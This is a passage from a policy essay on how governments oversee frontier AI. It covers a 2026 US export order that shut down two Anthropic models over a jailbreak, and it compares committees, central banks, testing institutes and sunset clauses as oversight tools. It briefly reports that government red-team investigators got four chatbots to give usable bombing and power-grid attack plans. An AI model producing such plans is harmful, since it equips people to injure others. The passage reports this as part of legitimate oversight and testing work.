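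The two sides were partly arguing about different risks. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced, and by that standard a worldwide shutdown was disproportionate, while officials seem to have been concerned with what Fable might produce if someone found a better jailbreak. An official told Axios that no other model on the market exceeded Mythos's capability level, which would explain why competitors received no letter. Anthropic replied that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but admitted that someone probably would eventually.

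Outsiders cannot tell whether the fault justified a recall, because the Commerce Department has not published its assessment and Anthropic itself made the comparison with other models. The repair does not settle the question either, since a filter trained within three weeks is consistent with both Sacks's claim that the company could easily have fixed the fault and Anthropic's claim that the fault did not justify a recall.

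### Eighteen days of checks

| Days after the letter | The order | Responses from outside the executive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both models go offline | Axios reports the letter and Anthropic announces the shutdown |
| 3–4 | Talks at the Commerce Department | Reuters reports the letter's contents and Bloomberg publishes it |
| 6 | Talks continue | Four House members send 12 questions |
| 11 | Talks continue | A customer sues |
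| 14 | Mythos cleared for listed organisations | The House members' deadline for a reply |
| 18 | Controls lifted | |
| About 35 | | Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler testifies |

The press was quickest, with Axios breaking the news on the first evening using details from an administration official. Anthropic announced the shutdown late that night. The government did not publish the order. A Cato Institute commentary objects that the government should have made the announcement, and that nobody could have adjusted their conduct to a rule they did not know existed. Outsiders know which laws Lutnick was relying on only because the letter was published, and much of the legal criticism depends on knowing that.

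*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, reproduces a letter to Lutnick from two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress. They asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, what would end the restriction, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they understood the 2018 Act to require. But four members cannot compel an answer, and a subpoena usually needs the support of a committee's majority.

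Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order covered them directly. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked a judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction, arguing that it could never catch up with competitors that moved ahead in the meantime. A week later the controls were gone, and Legion dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

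A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, so a lawsuit filed on the first Monday might have led to a ruling in time. Anthropic was the obvious company to bring one, but it chose to negotiate. It was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts and preparing to sell shares to the public, and it needed the Commerce Department's approval to get its best products back. Other companies in that position will often make the same choice, so the courts may never rule on this use of export law.

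A court challenge to software export rules can take years. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued in 1995 over the licence he needed to publish encryption code. An appeals panel ruled for him in 1999 on free speech grounds, but the full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). An ordinary licence application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an is-informed letter does not need their approval. Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said the government had made its own assessment of the risk through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Anthropic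 says the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department still has to explain why it found the old ones inadequate.

By then the order had ended more than two weeks earlier, so the testimony could not have changed it. The earlier responses may have added some pressure. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking for the controls to end, and foreign politicians complained loudly. But the government attributed the change to its technical work with Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick, in his 26 June letter, cited "significant progress" in the talks and reserved the right to change the licence terms and the list of approved users.

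As the controls ended, Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models, assign staff to work with government testers, and provide computing power for their research. The commitments may be sensible, and Anthropic says it wants legislators to make such rules law for every developer. So far, though, they are one company's promises, made while the government was restricting its main product, and no legislature or public comment process has examined them.

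People abroad had even less say, because they can complain to their own governments but cannot vote out the president Lutnick serves. The UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when it lost access, and a British member of parliament said hospitals had been using Fable.

### Safeguards the order avoided

Lutnick did not need an emergency declaration, because a permanent statute has authorized export controls since 2018. Trump did not have to name any emergency powers, notify Congress or publish a proclamation, and the order had no expiration date.

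Publication would have let journalists and House members begin examining the order's legal grounds on the first evening. Annual renewal would have made no difference, because the order lasted 18 days. The 2018 Act also lacks the emergency sanctions law's exemption for informational materials, although the export rules exempt some published software.

Court review is also weaker, because Congress has exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the law that normally lets judges strike down arbitrary agency decisions. A challenger has to argue instead that the department went beyond what its statute allows or violated the Constitution.

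Governments can act quickly without this much secrecy. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy and published the order with its reasons. It then published a list of the changes it wanted, and ChatGPT returned about four weeks after the ban. American officials could have published the legal basis for their order and the conditions for ending it, even though they could not safely have published a working jailbreak.

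### Requests, promises and voluntary reviews

Officials can sometimes get what they want without an order. Before June, they considered export controls because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. They held off after Anthropic withdrew the access, according to Duncan (2026) in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*. In late June, OpenAI, which had just seen a competitor lose its best models, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved. The administration had only asked it to do so, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

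| Tool | Whom it legally binds | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter, June 2026 | One company, under threat of criminal and civil penalties | Nothing, unless the company or a journalist reveals it |
| Executive order on model security, June 2026 | Federal agencies | The order, but not the tests, which are classified |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nobody | The text, which leaves the auditors' reports with company boards |
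| Cryptography request, reported December 2026 | Nobody | Press reports and the companies' statement |

President Trump signed the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), ten days before Lutnick's letter. It gave agencies 60 days to create classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. R Street reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day window, which Trump dropped after industry leaders argued that it would slow them down.

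The order creates no licensing power, but one section leaves in place any authority that agencies already have, including export controls. R Street sees Lutnick's letter as the system that the order had ruled out, because the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. That statement does not prohibit licensing under existing authority, so developers who took the order as a promise that they would not need permission had misread it.

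Kessler testified that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's voluntary procedure. A company that declines an early review has broken no rule, but it might still receive a letter. This makes the voluntary system more effective, since few companies will refuse. It also creates a duty in practice that Congress never passed and that the executive order explicitly disclaims.

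On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). This was three weeks after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from the AI industry, and the House was away campaigning. The companies agreed to monitor their models with internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check the controls, and have a board committee review the results. They were already doing some of this or had promised it before (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

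Trump called the accord "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it. He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). He also planned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). An independent audit could still catch problems that a company's own staff miss, but the forum that receives it, in Bovens's sense, belongs to the company being audited. According to the accord's text, legislators might eventually turn these steps into law, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called them a start. Congress had passed nothing on frontier models by then, so a voluntary audit was an improvement, but it also gave Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson a reason to say that no law was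 needed.

In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that coordinated with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

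Because this was a request, not an order, the companies could respond publicly without risking a penalty for disobedience. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research, saying that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The case for secrecy is also strong, since banks and hospitals need time to replace a weak code before criminals learn how to break it. The NSA has interests on both sides, because it protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones. It may therefore want to keep a weakness secret for longer than public safety requires, and someone outside the agency with access to the classified findings would have to judge whether it was doing so.

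## Can standing committees and other permanent bodies act between elections?

A standing committee is a permanent committee of a legislature with a fixed subject and its own powers. It can question a company within weeks, and one with security clearance could examine the weaknesses in cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic reported to the government. But in most democracies a committee can only investigate and recommend, and a new rule needs a vote of the full chamber. A few countries give committees more power, as the United States did for atomic energy from 1946 to 1977. Governments also have permanent expert bodies, such as central banks and AI testing institutes, which work all year but are less directly accountable to voters.

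### What a committee can do alone

A congressional committee normally gives a week's notice of a hearing but can shorten that for good cause. It can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over records, without the full chamber's approval. The majority controls this power and often lets the chair use it alone.

Congressional committees acted within weeks when Jensen Huang resigned from the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026, a resignation the board reversed within two weeks. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists an interview with three House committees on 1 December, another with Nvidia's general counsel the next day, and a Senate hearing on 3 December. At the hearing, Huang said he now believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces the export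 controls, was no longer on the witness list by then.

A witness who refuses to comply can slow an inquiry, because the committee then needs the full chamber or a court to enforce its subpoena. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for sex. The Senate voted 96–0 the following March to enforce the subpoena, and in August, ten months after it was issued, a judge ordered him to comply. An AI company that held out for ten months would probably have replaced the model under investigation by then. Officials can hold out longer. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021.

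Spending committees can also write conditions into a funding bill, such as a ban on an agency spending money on untested models, but these conditions bind only after both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it. Agencies are free to ignore the instructions that committees publish alongside the bill, but they seldom do, because they will be asking the same members for money the next year.

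### Committees that can pass laws or stand in for parliament

In Italy, a committee of either house can pass an ordinary bill without a vote of the full house. Committee seats are divided in proportion to party strength. Until the final vote, the government, a tenth of the house or a fifth of the committee can send the bill back to the full house, so the procedure works only for bills with little opposition. Committees passed most Italian laws in the first decades after the Second World War. Many of these laws gave small benefits to particular groups and attracted little public attention.

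Italy's constitution also reserves some bills for the full house, including any that give law-making power to the government. The AI law of September 2025 did this, so a committee could not enact it alone, and it took 16 months to pass. Technical laws often delegate details to the government, which limits how useful the committee procedure is for AI.

In Spain, each house of parliament has a permanent deputation of at least 21 members, drawn from the parties in proportion to their seats. It sits between sessions and after parliament dissolves for an election, and it can call the house back from recess. After a dissolution, the lower house's deputation also votes on the government's emergency decrees, which need approval within 30 days. In April 2019, weeks before a general election, it approved decrees on parental leave and rents.

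A similar body could have sat in Washington while House members were away campaigning in autumn 2026. It might not have changed much, because the majority that chose to leave would also have controlled a deputation with the same party balance as the House.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once gave a committee nearly everything that advocates of an AI committee could ask for. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the atomic programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It also created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee the commission, with at most five members from each chamber belonging to the same party.

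The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", including about secret work. Members could therefore question a decision while officials were still making it, instead of reading about it in an annual report. A 1954 law extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work. It also required some decisions, such as agreements to share nuclear technology with other countries, to be put before the committee for 30 days before they took effect, so that members could object.

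The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had exclusive control of atomic energy bills in both chambers of Congress, so it didn't have to negotiate with rival committees. It was the only permanent joint committee in modern times that could send bills to the floor. The same 18 members recommended identical text to the House and the Senate, then settled any differences between the versions the two chambers passed. From 1963, the Atomic Energy Commission also needed a law each year authorising its whole budget, which the joint committee drafted.

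This made the committee quick and very powerful, and it used that power mostly to promote atomic energy. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, its chair, Brien McMahon, pressed President Harry Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb, although most members of the Atomic Energy Commission opposed it. The public heard almost nothing of the argument before Truman announced his decision in January 1950.

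The committee was just as supportive of the nuclear industry. In 1957 it produced the Price-Anderson Act, which limited total compensation for a reactor accident to $560 million, with taxpayers covering $500 million. A study the committee had requested estimated that same year that a very severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. When the commission updated the study in the mid-1960s, it told the committee, as the law required, that the damage could be worse than the 1957 estimate. Congress renewed the limit in 1965, but the commission did not release the update's working papers to the public until 1973.

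By 1974, critics were attacking the US Atomic Energy Commission for promoting nuclear power while also regulating it. That October, Congress split those jobs between two agencies. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy kept both jobs until 1977, when the House took away its power over bills and Congress abolished it, dividing its work among several committees.

The committee's exclusive control over bills let it act quickly but also removed the rivals who might have challenged its view of reactor safety. An AI committee with the same exclusive control would end the disputes over jurisdiction that held up bills in 2026, but if the industry won over its members, no other committee could easily correct them.

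The right to information would also be harder to copy. In 1946 the government owned nearly everything that mattered in atomic energy, so a duty on one agency covered almost all the secrets. Private companies hold most of the important facts about frontier models, so Congress would have to put the duty on them directly. For government secrets, the congressional intelligence committees already have a similar right to be "fully and currently informed". They are well placed to ask whether the National Security Agency wants to keep a cryptographic weakness secret for too long, although their members could tell the public little of the answer.

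### Why Congress cannot give a committee a veto

For decades Congress had another quick way to control agencies, the legislative veto. A statute would delegate a power to the executive but let one chamber, both chambers or even a committee cancel the executive's decisions without the president's agreement.

The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Rai Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and an immigration judge let him remain because deportation would cause extreme hardship. In December 1975 the House cancelled that decision for him and five other people, without a debate or a recorded vote. The Court held that the House had in effect made law, and that the Constitution allows Congress to do so only if both chambers pass a measure and send it to the president.

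Justice Byron White pointed out in dissent that nearly 200 statutes contained legislative vetoes. Without them, he argued, Congress would have to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and giving up control to the agencies. AI makes that choice harder, because detailed laws about it go out of date quickly. But Chadha's own case is a good argument for the majority, since the House reversed a judge's decision about six people with hardly anyone paying attention.

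A modern AI law therefore could not let a committee cancel a shutdown order or a new compute threshold. It could still require the regulator to notify the committee and wait, as the 1954 law did. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a fast procedure for striking down new agency rules, which a Senate minority cannot filibuster. But the president can veto the resolution, so Congress mostly uses the procedure just after a change of president, against the previous administration's rules.

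Committees also keep some vetoes informally. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan objected to provisions that required NASA to get committee approval before exceeding certain spending limits. The House Appropriations Committee proposed to remove both the approval requirement and NASA's permission to exceed the limits. NASA's administrator then offered to keep asking for approval without a law that required it. An AI agency that needed flexible funding might make a similar bargain, but a company could not challenge it as easily as a published rule.

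### The 2026 proposals for a committee or commission

Several Democratic senators proposed new bodies in the autumn of 2026. After Jacob Coxon left the AI industry with a public warning, Ruben Gallego asked the Senate's leaders to create a select committee, which is set up for a particular task, at the start of the next Congress. His office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* describes a panel with bipartisan leadership and subpoena power that would recommend legislation. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports a similar call from Ben Ray Luján.

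The idea then became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority. On 19 November John Hickenlooper wrote to both candidates, asking them to consider a select committee that would "complement" the existing ones (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). The challenger, Chris Van Hollen, preferred a joint committee of both chambers. He also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, an expert body that advised Congress until Congress stopped funding it in 1995 (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). Chuck Schumer's spokesperson replied that Schumer had been preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs for months. Schumer won on 1 December (ABC News, *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026), so the existing committees are likely to handle AI for now.

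None of these plans would clearly take bills away from the existing committees. That makes a new panel easier to create, but a panel that only recommends bills adds a step before the other committees start work. Gallego's list of subjects runs from national security and jobs to children, elections and energy, which would overlap with the work of most Senate committees. Van Hollen treats the overlap as a reason for the joint committee, since AI concerns every standing committee and none of them covers the whole subject. His is the better argument for long-term oversight, but another committee could easily delay the three frontier AI bills already in draft.

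A new committee can work quickly if the leadership wants results. The Senate created a special committee on space in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, and put its majority leader, Lyndon Johnson, in charge. By the end of July the president had signed the law that created NASA, and the Senate had voted to make the committee permanent. It lasted until 1977. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, hopes for similar urgency about AI that automates AI research.

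Sputnik alarmed both parties, but Republicans and Democrats disagree about AI. Hickenlooper's letter won't ease that disagreement, because it lists "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust" as one benefit of the committee. The equal leadership Gallego proposes would appeal more to Republicans, but it could also let either party block a subpoena.

A commission would bring in outsiders. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes one made up of committee leaders, former officials, independent experts, public interest groups and companies, including AI developers. It would examine what the government should do, the responsibilities of developers and the businesses using their models, how they should share information about risks, and which foreign agreements are most urgent. Its first report would be due within six months. At METR's latest rate, the time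 horizon would more than triple in that period, so the report would be more useful on how to organise government than on what current models can do. Baird also wants some measures immediately, such as independent reviewers inside the companies, which partly answers the objection that a commission is an excuse to wait.

Baird's main precedent, the 9/11 Commission, was slower. Congress created it 14 months after the attacks, and it reported 20 months later. A private task force had already spent six months on a plan for sharing intelligence, and Baird credits the task force with giving the commission a head start. Congress also set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, and it finished in March 2021. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. A judge ruled that the commission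 must open its records and meetings to the public, but only after a privacy group sued.

The Senate's work on AI took place largely in private. In 2023, Schumer held nine "AI Insight Forums" at which technology executives spoke to senators without the public or press present. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that this secrecy is part of why later AI bills failed, because few people understood the proposals or the need for them. Party disagreement explains those failures at least as well. Hickok and Rotenberg's objection to excluding the public is harder to answer, because nobody outside the room could check what the executives told the senators. It is reasonable to close a session on the details of a working cyberattack, but companies should give their opinions of bills in public.

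### Central banks and the fixed calendar

Central banks make frequent decisions without waiting for legislation. The Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates has 12 voting members and eight scheduled meetings a year. It announces its decision the same day and publishes minutes three weeks later, and its chair testifies to Congress twice a year. It can also act between meetings, as it did twice in March 2020. An AI committee on that schedule could revise compute thresholds or required safety tests about every six and a half weeks. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon grows by about a third in that time.

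Elected politicians can hold such a committee to account because they give it a goal they can check. In Britain the government sets an inflation target of 2%, and the governor of the Bank of England must write a public letter if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. AI safety has no comparable number, since even METR's time horizon measures capability rather than danger. Legislators would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable before experts could choose how to stay below that level, and much of the disagreement in Congress is about how much risk to accept.

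The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is a closer match, since it tries to prevent rare disasters. It can require banks to hold a buffer of extra capital. The committee can cut this buffer immediately, as it did in March 2020, but it normally gives banks a year to meet an increase. An AI committee would instead need the power to tighten safeguards immediately and a slower procedure, including public comment, for loosening them.

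### The AI Office and the testing institutes

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers of the existing AI bodies. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send it a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel can act on new evidence without waiting for a scheduled review, which can reduce the lag in recognizing risks. The Commission, whose officials the European Parliament can question, then decides whether to investigate.

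| Body | Powers | Speed | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Demand information, test models, order withdrawal; the Commission can impose fines | Can open a case at any time, but has little record yet | European Commission, with review by the EU courts |
| EU scientific panel | Send alerts, ask the Commission to demand information | When its experts find a risk | No direct line to voters; the Commission appoints it |
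| US testing center | Test models by agreement | Weeks, often before release | Commerce Secretary |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models by agreement, publish research | Weeks, often before release | Technology secretary |

The American and British institutes depend on companies for access to models. When the American export order of June 2026 cut the British institute off from Fable and Mythos, neither the institute nor its minister could do much about it. A company that offers early access can also decide how much time and information testers get. Its cooperation is valuable, but testers who may need its next model have a reason not to offend the company.

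The US center has no statute of its own to protect it. In 2024 Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young proposed a bill to give it one. The Senate Commerce Committee announced that more than 45 technology organisations supported the bill, but Congress did not pass it. The center has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Kornbluh puts its budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs.

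Its secrecy is also a problem. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration how it judges whether a model threatens national security (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Kirsten Gillibrand, who led them, sits on the Intelligence and Armed Services committees, so if she had to ask by public letter, most members of Congress probably knew even less.

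### Who can dismiss the experts

From 1935, the Supreme Court let Congress protect the heads of many independent agencies from dismissal over policy disagreements. The Court has now allowed the president to dismiss most of them at will, as Kornbluh notes. This greatly weakens the central bank model for AI in the United States. In an interim order in May 2025, the Court distinguished the Federal Reserve as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" with a distinct history, but a new AI commission would lack that history.

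The ruling can be defended on democratic grounds, because voters choose the president, and a president who cannot dismiss a regulator can blame it for failures. But President Trump cannot run again, and if he dismissed a commissioner for restricting a favoured company's model, it could be years before voters judged his party for it. Kornbluh proposes an agency with its own funding and specific duties that courts can enforce. This would make it harder to cut off the agency's money or ignore the law, but would not protect commissioners from dismissal.

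Congress could put the testers in its own branch instead. The Government Accountability Office already works for Congress and tests AI models, and the president cannot dismiss its head at will. Kornbluh recounts that in November 2026 its investigators, posing as attackers, got four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, to produce usable plans for bombing a target and disabling the power grid, in less than 12 hours each time. However, the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give executive powers to an official it can remove. Testers who work for Congress could publish results that embarrassed the White House, but an executive agency or a court would have to order the company to act on them.

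## Do sunset clauses keep hurried laws under control?

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Legislators often add one when they pass a law within days, because members who have had no time to study a bill accept it more readily if it is temporary. Since the 1970s, legislatures have kept renewing most of the best-known laws of this kind, though sometimes with better safeguards. Useful laws have also lapsed during unrelated disputes. Congress would run both risks with a temporary AI law, such as a 2026 draft that would have blocked some state laws for three years.

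### How a law passes in days

In Britain, the government can schedule every stage of a bill in the House of Commons for a single day. The US House can suspend its rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes and prevents amendments from the floor, but the bill then needs a two-thirds majority to pass. The Senate can skip most of its procedure if no senator objects.

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law in Britain. It let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers ban people from Great Britain. The home secretary, Roy Jenkins, called the powers "draconian". They would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed them.

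Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The House approved the final text the day after it was introduced. The Bush administration wanted permanent powers, but House negotiators, including senior Republicans, insisted that 16 of the surveillance sections expire after four years.

In 2009 the House of Lords Constitution Committee recommended that ministers who want to rush a bill through Parliament explain the need for speed, and say whether the bill has a sunset clause and, if not, why not.

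### The case for temporary laws

An expiry date changes who has to win a vote. Repealing a permanent US law takes a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Renewing a temporary one takes exactly the same. Forty-one senators can therefore save a permanent law from repeal, or end a temporary one by blocking its renewal. (A declared national emergency works differently, because the president can renew it alone.)

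Jacob Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that an expiry date helps lawmakers learn. They can pass a limited measure while they know little, watch what happens, and decide again with better information. An agency that needs its powers renewed also has a reason to tell the legislature how it has used them.

In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), Sofia Ranchordás distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental legislation, which tries a rule on a limited group for a limited time and requires an evaluation before anyone extends it. A health ministry might let 20 hospitals use diagnostic AI under relaxed rules for two years and compare their errors with those of other hospitals. An ordinary sunset clause sets a date for the next decision but does not produce that comparison. If nobody collects evidence before that date, legislators will know little more when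 they vote on renewal than they did when they passed the law.

### What legislatures did when the date came

| Law | Time from introduction to law | First expiry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention of Terrorism Act 1974 (UK) | About 2 days | 6 months | Renewed or re-enacted until permanent law replaced it in 2001 |
| PATRIOT Act's 16 temporary sections, 2001 (US) | 3 days for the final text | 4 years | 14 made permanent in 2006, 2 expired in 2020 |
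| Protect America Act 2007 (US) | 4 days | 6 months | Expired, then replaced by section 702 five months later |
| Coronavirus Act 2020 (UK) | 6 days | 2 years | Most temporary powers expired on time or earlier |

Britain's law was due to expire after six months, but versions of it remained in force for 26 years. Parliament voted regularly on whether to renew it, but members could only accept or reject each renewal, not amend it. Jenkins later wrote that he would have been horrified to learn in 1974 that the law would still be in force nearly two decades later.

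The PATRIOT Act's expiry dates did more, but only once the public knew what the government was doing. Section 215, one of the two sections that stayed temporary, let investigators obtain business records. The National Security Agency secretly used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress renewed the section in 2010 and 2011, when many members did not know about the programme. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013.

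The next expiry date, in June 2015, gave opponents leverage. The Senate's leader, Mitch McConnell, wanted to renew the section unchanged but could not get the votes. The section lapsed for about two days before the Senate voted 67–32 for a bill that ended bulk collection. In 2020 the two chambers could not agree on another renewal, and both remaining sections expired, more than 18 years after Congress passed them as temporary measures.

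The Coronavirus Act is the best case for sunset clauses. The Commons passed it in a day without a vote, but ministers had to report on it every two months and MPs had to vote on it every six. MPs voted to keep it by 330 to 24 in September 2020, after a 90-minute debate, and by 484 to 76 the following March. Ministers dropped some powers early, and nearly all the rest ended in March 2022.

The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 expired fairly easily because the pandemic had eased and ministers hardly needed its powers. Prosecutors reviewed the first 44 charges under the Act and found that all were mistakes. Ministers had imposed the lockdowns under the 1984 public health law instead, so Parliament's six-monthly vote on the Act never covered the restrictions that affected people most.

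Few studies systematically count how many laws with sunset clauses are renewed and how many expire. The broadest experience comes from American states, 36 of which passed laws between 1976 and 1981 that set expiry dates for government agencies. By 1990 about a dozen had repealed or suspended these laws, partly because the reviews took so much time and ended so few agencies. The laws covered bodies such as licensing boards, not emergency powers, but they suggest that reviewing everything on a schedule takes a lot of time and effort even when nothing urgent is at stake.

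Governments will probably find it harder to let an AI law expire than a pandemic law, because infections fell, while an AI capability that frightened legislators into acting will still exist two years later. It is more realistic to hope that an expiry date will force governments to improve the law.

### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. A court approves the procedures for up to a year at a time. The government had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the official estimate cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collect messages between Americans and these targets, and the main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages.

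Congress has set a new expiry date each time it has renewed Section 702, and has generally used the renewals to amend the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The 2024 renewal made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026). The renewal wrote the FBI's approval procedures for searches into law and banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. But it also widened the range of companies that the government could compel to help, and added drug trafficking to the permitted subjects. So when the executive badly wants a renewal, supporters of the law as well as critics can use it to get the changes they want.

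The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Some of that fall came before the 2024 renewal, so the renewal does not explain all of it. Still, an agency that expects a vote on its powers has a good reason to use them more carefully, which is the kind of anticipation Bovens describes.

In 2026 Congress postponed section 702's expiry from 20 April to 12 June but did not renew it. President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a federal housing official, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to support any extension while Pulte was in line for the job, and Trump said he would oppose one unless Congress paired it with an election bill (American Subcontractors Association, *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension*). On 5 June seven Republicans joined Democrats to block an extension in the Senate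 (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198 (Miller, *Congress Fails to Renew FISA Section 702, Creating Surveillance Uncertainty*, 2026). Members then left town (McDaniel, 2026), and the section expired the next day.

The surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay in force until they expire, and companies must still comply with them. The court had approved a new one-year order in March, so collection can run until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law authorizing it ended. This transition rule avoids a sudden loss of intelligence, but it also lets the executive weaken a sunset clause by obtaining a new order shortly before the deadline.

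The public cannot read that order. In April, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish it within 15 days, but it was still secret in early December. Without it, most voters and outside experts cannot judge how the court views the programme that Congress is being asked to restore.

The timing of the next vote is also disputed. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that the top Democrats on both intelligence committees want to renew the section before the members elected in November take their seats. One plan is to add it to the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups object that doing so without a proper debate and vote would be "a serious procedural and substantive failure".

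### When useful laws lapse

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with the government and each other. It had a ten-year sunset clause and, despite wide support, expired on 30 September 2025 during a government shutdown. Congress took 43 days to restore it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), the law lapsed again for several days early in 2026, and the series of short renewals has left companies unsure whether they can rely on it.

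Part of the delay comes from Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly resisted renewing the law without changes. Industry groups want it extended to 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

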